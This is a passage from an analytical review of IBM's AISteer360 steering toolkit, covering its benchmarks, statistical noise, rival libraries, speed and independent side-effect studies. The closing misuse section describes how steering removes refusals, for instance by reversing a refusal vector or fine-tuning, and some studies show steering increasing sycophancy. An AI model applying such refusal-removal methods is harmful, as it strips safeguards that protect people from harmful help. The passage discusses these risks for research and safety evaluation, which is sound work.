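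IBM attributed DPO's poor showing to the small training set of 4,871 pairs, but another cause may be that the training hardly changed the model. Before training, the new model and the original are identical, so both fractions in the DPO loss equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. In the training log, the loss was still about 0.686 after two passes through the data. For the later study, IBM raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by a factor of 20 for this model and changed the format of the training data. The earlier pairs had questions without options and answers written out in words, although the test asked for a letter. The later pairs resemble the test. Because IBM made these changes at the same time, DPO's improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

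### Combining two methods for truthfulness

IBM's *Composite Steering for Truthfulness* tests the toolkit's main selling point, combining methods from different categories. It uses 147 TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions, language and the paranormal. PASTA makes six attention heads attend more to an instruction to answer truthfully and avoid popular misconceptions. IBM chose so few heads because steering too many can damage the model's ability to respond, but the paper's instruction-following study steers every head in 16 layers.

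DeAL searches for an answer $a$ with a high reward:

$$r(a) = \max_{c \in C} R(a,c) - \max_{w \in W} R(a,w)$$

$C$ is the set of correct reference answers to the question, and $W$ is the set of incorrect ones. $R$ is ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. In IBM's example, the statement that swallowed gum passes through the digestive system scores 0.131, and the claim that it stays in the stomach for seven years scores −0.161.

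IBM tried three strengths for PASTA and three lookaheads (the number of tokens added in each round) for DeAL. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Each cell below gives the share of truthful answers, then the share of informative ones, averaged over five trials.

| | Without DeAL | DeAL, lookahead 25 | DeAL, lookahead 20 | DeAL, lookahead 15 |
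|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without PASTA | 0.279 / 0.869 | 0.403 / 0.688 | 0.423 / 0.649 | 0.483 / 0.540 |
| PASTA, strength 1 | 0.248 / 0.878 | 0.411 / 0.701 | 0.427 / 0.652 | 0.457 / 0.550 |
| PASTA, strength 5 | 0.291 / 0.898 | 0.444 / 0.680 | 0.472 / 0.653 | 0.483 / 0.565 |
| PASTA, strength 20 | 0.273 / 0.897 | 0.465 / 0.652 | 0.495 / 0.656 | 0.491 / 0.556 |

PASTA alone made little difference. DeAL with a lookahead of 20 raised truthfulness from 0.279 to 0.423, and adding PASTA at strength 20 raised it to 0.495 with almost no further change in informativeness. The model gave far fewer informative answers under both DeAL settings than it did unsteered.

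IBM's explanation is that PASTA improves the candidates DeAL chooses from. When the model consistently produces a misconception, all of DeAL's candidates are versions of the same wrong answer, so the search has nothing better to choose. PASTA improves them by keeping the model's attention on the instruction. Miehling and colleagues suggest that PASTA makes the candidates more varied, which fits the results better. If PASTA improved the typical answer, it should have helped on its own, whereas more variety helps only when something selects the best candidate. Neither explanation includes measurements of the candidates, so neither is confirmed.

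The study's main weakness is that DeAL uses the reference answers to the question the model is answering and steers towards the correct ones. These answers would not be available for a new question, and if they were, steering would be unnecessary. The rise from 0.279 to 0.423 shows that DeAL can find text resembling a known answer, but not that it would make a model more truthful in use. The comparison between DeAL with and without PASTA is fairer, because both have access to the same reference answers.

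### How much of the gain is noise

The first two rows of the table accidentally show how much scores vary by chance, because they describe the same model. The March 2026 code for PASTA adds the logarithm of the strength to the model's raw attention scores, so at a strength of 1 it adds zero and changes nothing. The two rows' truthfulness scores still differ by 0.031, 0.008, 0.004 and 0.026 from left to right. Random generation alone can therefore produce a difference of 0.03, even after averaging five trials.

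By this standard, PASTA's effect without DeAL is indistinguishable from zero. Adding PASTA to DeAL seems to have a real effect, but a smaller one than in the best cell. Averaged over the three lookaheads, truthfulness is 0.434 in the two rows where PASTA is absent or inactive, 0.466 at strength 5 and 0.484 at strength 20. The gain at the highest strength is about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the best combination. Average informativeness changes by less than one point.

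The noise also affects IBM's observation that the Pareto frontier consists largely of combined pipelines. Three of the four settings on it nominally combine PASTA with DeAL, but one of those three uses PASTA at strength 1, which makes it equivalent to DeAL alone with a lookahead of 25. It reached the frontier only because it happened to score slightly better than the identical setting in the row above.

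### Truncated answers and an unreliable judge

DeAL probably loses informativeness because many of its answers stop in the middle of a sentence. One about the Declaration of Independence ends with "August 2, 18", and another stops before saying what happens when someone types their PIN backwards into a cash machine. In the October 2025 code, a later, longer text replaces an earlier one only if it earns a higher reward. The reference answers are short and ROUGE-L penalises extra words, so an unfinished fragment from the first round can easily score higher than the longer texts that follow. Consistent with this explanation, informativeness falls from 0.688 to 0.540 as the lookahead shrinks from 25 tokens to 15. Accepting only complete answers might recover much of the loss.

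The judge also makes mistakes. IBM prints sample answers to a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The unsteered model correctly answered 2 August 1776, after mentioning the formal adoption on 4 July, but the judge rated its answers untruthful in all five trials. The combined pipeline gave the same date, and the judge rated its answers truthful in all five trials but never informative, even though the question asked only for the date.

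## Who uses it and how it compares with other steering software

IBM ran all of these benchmarks. As of December 2026, no research group outside IBM appears to have published results obtained with AISteer360. Most of the visible activity around the toolkit is promotion by IBM.

### IBM's demonstrations and the signs of outside use

On 2 December 2025, IBM gave a three-hour demonstration of AISteer360 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It also used In-Context Explainability 360 (ICX360), an IBM library that helps explain why a model produced a particular output. Miehling and Wei's *Learning to Steer LLMs with AI Steerability 360 and In-Context Explainability 360* describes a plan in which participants use ICX360 to investigate an unwanted output and then choose a steering method that fits the explanation. They then use AISteer360 to test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone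 and whether other behaviours have changed.

IBM Research built a hands-on lab around the same idea, with toxic output as the running example. Participants in the lab also explain the steered model's outputs and use what they learn to refine the controls. IBM's descriptions of the two events include no results, so it is unclear whether the explanations lead to better choices than trial and error.

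One outside group, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), cites the toolkit. They built a rival library called EasySteer at Zhejiang University, and the September 2026 version of their paper mentions AISteer360 but does not include it in its comparisons.

AISteer360 may have users despite the lack of published results, since companies and students often publish nothing. But its main purpose is to compare steering methods, and researchers who used it for that would probably write a paper. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. IBM designed AISteer360 for similar comparisons, but the researchers released their own code, SteerScope.

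### Does any other library cover all four categories?

Miehling and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no existing framework spanned all four categories, and that existing frameworks notably lacked support for steering during decoding. They listed ten tools for state control, including EasySteer and IBM's own vLLM Hook. Both run on vLLM, a fast open-source engine for serving language models.

| | AISteer360 | EasySteer | vLLM Hook |
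|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | All four | State | State |
| Inference engine | Hugging Face's transformers | vLLM | vLLM |
| Evaluation tools | Tasks, metrics, repeated trials and parameter sweeps | Worked examples, and a web page that shows steered and unsteered answers side by side | Programs that analyse the model's internal values, for instance to detect malicious prompts |
| Measured speed | None in the paper | 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two libraries based on transformers | About 9 times as fast as steering in transformers |

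The claim about four categories holds when AISteer360 is compared with these two and with SteeringSafety, a benchmark whose code implements five activation steering methods. SteerScope, which appeared seven months after the claim, comes closest. It covers prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, but none of its 23 methods works by changing the decoding.

The complaint about decoding is weaker, because Hugging Face's transformers library, on which IBM built AISteer360, already lets users supply functions that change the token scores. The library doesn't include methods such as RAD or DeAL, though, so AISteer360 still saves users work.

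EasySteer covers only one category of steering but offers more within it than AISteer360 does. It can apply several steering vectors at once and lets the user choose what happens when two act on the same token, whereas AISteer360 accepts only one state control. EasySteer also works with models that process images, and with the routers that some models use to send each token to different parts of the network.

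### Why large tests are slow

IBM chose the transformers library because it gives access to a model's internals and can also train the model. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that the library is much slower than vLLM, which limits large tests such as MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions.

Much of vLLM's speed comes from techniques that make it hard to intervene in a model's computation. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes three. vLLM records the sequence of operations a graphics processor performs and replays it without involving the main processor. An ordinary hook runs Python code in the middle of this sequence, so it can't be part of the recording. vLLM also regroups requests at every step, which keeps the graphics processor busy when some answers finish before others. And it computes attention in small blocks without storing the full table of attention shares.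 PASTA changes those shares, and the example code in IBM's paper selects a slower mode that computes the whole table.

Xu and colleagues measured the difference on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They used all-zero steering vectors, which kept outputs the same length across libraries. The table shows tokens generated per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens, with steering at every layer.

| Library | Engine | One prompt at a time | Many prompts together |
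|---|---|---|---|
| repeng | transformers | 34.7 | 317 |
| pyreft | transformers | 27.9 | 653 |
| EasySteer | vLLM | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| No steering | vLLM | 67.8 | 7,563 |

When processing one prompt at a time, EasySteer was only about twice as fast as the other two, so most of its advantage comes from handling many prompts together. AISteer360's version of CAST can't benefit from this, because users have to submit prompts one by one.

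If a model wrote 200 tokens for each of MMLU's 14,000 questions, it would produce 2.8 million tokens. That would take about two and a half hours at repeng's speed and less than seven minutes at EasySteer's. A study with six strengths and ten trials, like IBM's test of PASTA, would need 60 such runs, which would take about six days with repeng and less than seven hours with EasySteer. AISteer360 wasn't in the speed test, and the two transformers libraries differ in speed by a factor of two, so these figures are only a rough guide to its speed.

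EasySteer may not be this fast for every method. Blum and colleagues say its optimised mode supports only some steering methods, and the others run much more slowly. They have a competing system to promote, but it also shows that the problem can be solved by building the steering into vLLM's recorded sequence. Their main example is a conditional refusal method based on CAST.

IBM has its own partial solution in vLLM Hook. The project began when David Cox, an IBM Research vice-president, asked whether his researchers' techniques worked on vLLM. In *vLLM.hook*, their slides for a machine-learning conference, Ko and Chen (2026) report that one activation steering task took 25.1 seconds in transformers and 2.7 seconds with vLLM Hook, about the same as unsteered vLLM.

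Miehling and colleagues said in March 2026 that they were aiming to support vLLM Hook in AISteer360, but there is no sign that they have done so. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 4 November 2026) cites AISteer360 but mentions no connection between the two libraries. Ching-Yun Ko works on both, so a lack of contact between the teams can't explain this.

The two libraries would work well together for methods that add a vector. AISteer360 can calculate the steering vector, and vLLM Hook, which relies on other software for that step, can load it from a file. For now, users would have to transfer the vector themselves. vLLM Hook has also attracted some outside interest. IBM's *vLLM.hook* page on GitHub had 154 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, in August 2026, and the November report credits eight community contributors.

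### What independent tests found about side effects

Slow tests are a particular problem for steering because a method can change behaviours its user never thought to check. Two independent studies looked for such side effects on a large scale.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with between two and eight billion weights. They tried to suppress refusals, reduce two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and reduce two kinds of social bias. After each intervention, they tested the model on 18 datasets that also covered sycophancy, reasoning, morality and political views. They summarised the results with two measures:

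$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d} \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

$T$ is the set of datasets for the behaviour being steered, and $O$ contains all the others. The model scores $y_d$ on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ afterwards. Raising the target score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.5. If two other scores change by +0.1 and −0.3, entanglement is about 0.22. Because the formula squares the changes, an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental harm of the same size.

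All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning was mostly preserved. Miehling and colleagues suggest MMLU as a way to check whether activation steering has damaged a model, but MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning, so it could miss most of these changes.

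Of the five methods, AISteer360 includes only CAA. When Siu and colleagues used CAA to reduce bias, its ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was negative on two of the three models. Entanglement can't be negative, so CAA must have made the bias worse on those two models.

They also tested conditional steering modelled on CAST. It suppressed refusals as effectively as unrestricted steering, with fewer side effects. It did badly on bias, probably because questions about bias look much like the ordinary instructions it was meant to leave unsteered.

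The size of the side effects also depends on how carefully the user chooses the settings. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. IBM's sycophancy example doesn't include this check.

Yang and colleagues asked whether activation steering is worth its side effects when a prompt could have the same effect. They steered two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights, to express 500 concepts, such as a topic or a style. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table shows changes in these scores from the unsteered smaller model on English prompts, for 50 of the concepts.

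| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a learned method that steers every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean, a close relative of CAA | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

They also combined 11 measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to harmful requests. On both models, no activation method steered more strongly than the written prompt without causing more side effects. AISteer360 has no control that writes such a prompt, but users can write an instruction themselves, and these results suggest they should try that first.

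The comparison may be unfair to DiffMean. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models because several of the learned methods use that layer. That is late in the smaller model, which has only 26 layers, whereas the original CAA experiments got their best results less than halfway through a model. Prompting may also work better for topics and styles than for sycophancy, which a model can show without being asked to. Users can also adjust the strength of activation steering gradually, which they can't do with a written prompt.

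DiffMean needed less data. It kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few training examples, which is useful to someone who can't collect thousands.

The two studies tested several methods in AISteer360's library (CAA, DiffMean, conditional steering, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA), but not PASTA or any of the output controls. Little work has measured the side effects of the omitted methods, apart from their inventors' papers and IBM's small benchmarks.

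### Misuse

In Siu and colleagues' tests, steering worked best at removing refusals. Before steering, the models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Two methods that remove a refusal direction from the activations raised this to more than half on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. AISteer360 includes neither method, but a user could reverse the sign of a refusal vector or use the fine-tuning wrappers for the same purpose.

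Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the toolkit to make a model engage with harmful requests. They argue that people are already exploiting steering mechanisms, and that a better understanding of how far a model can be steered helps expose and reduce the risks.

The first part of the reply is fairly convincing. Anyone who can run AISteer360 on a model already has its weights, and other free software offers similar methods. The toolkit probably makes misuse a little easier without enabling much that was impossible before. Xu and colleagues respond to the same concern by asking EasySteer users to keep to legitimate research and safety work and to disclose any change in a model's behaviour. But EasySteer has the same open licence as AISteer360, so these are only requests.

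The benefit to safety is more speculative, because it depends on people using the toolkit to measure risks. IBM's featured benchmarks don't test whether steering makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Miehling and colleagues plan to add a standard set of behavioural tests for steered models, which would help catch side effects users hadn't thought to look for.
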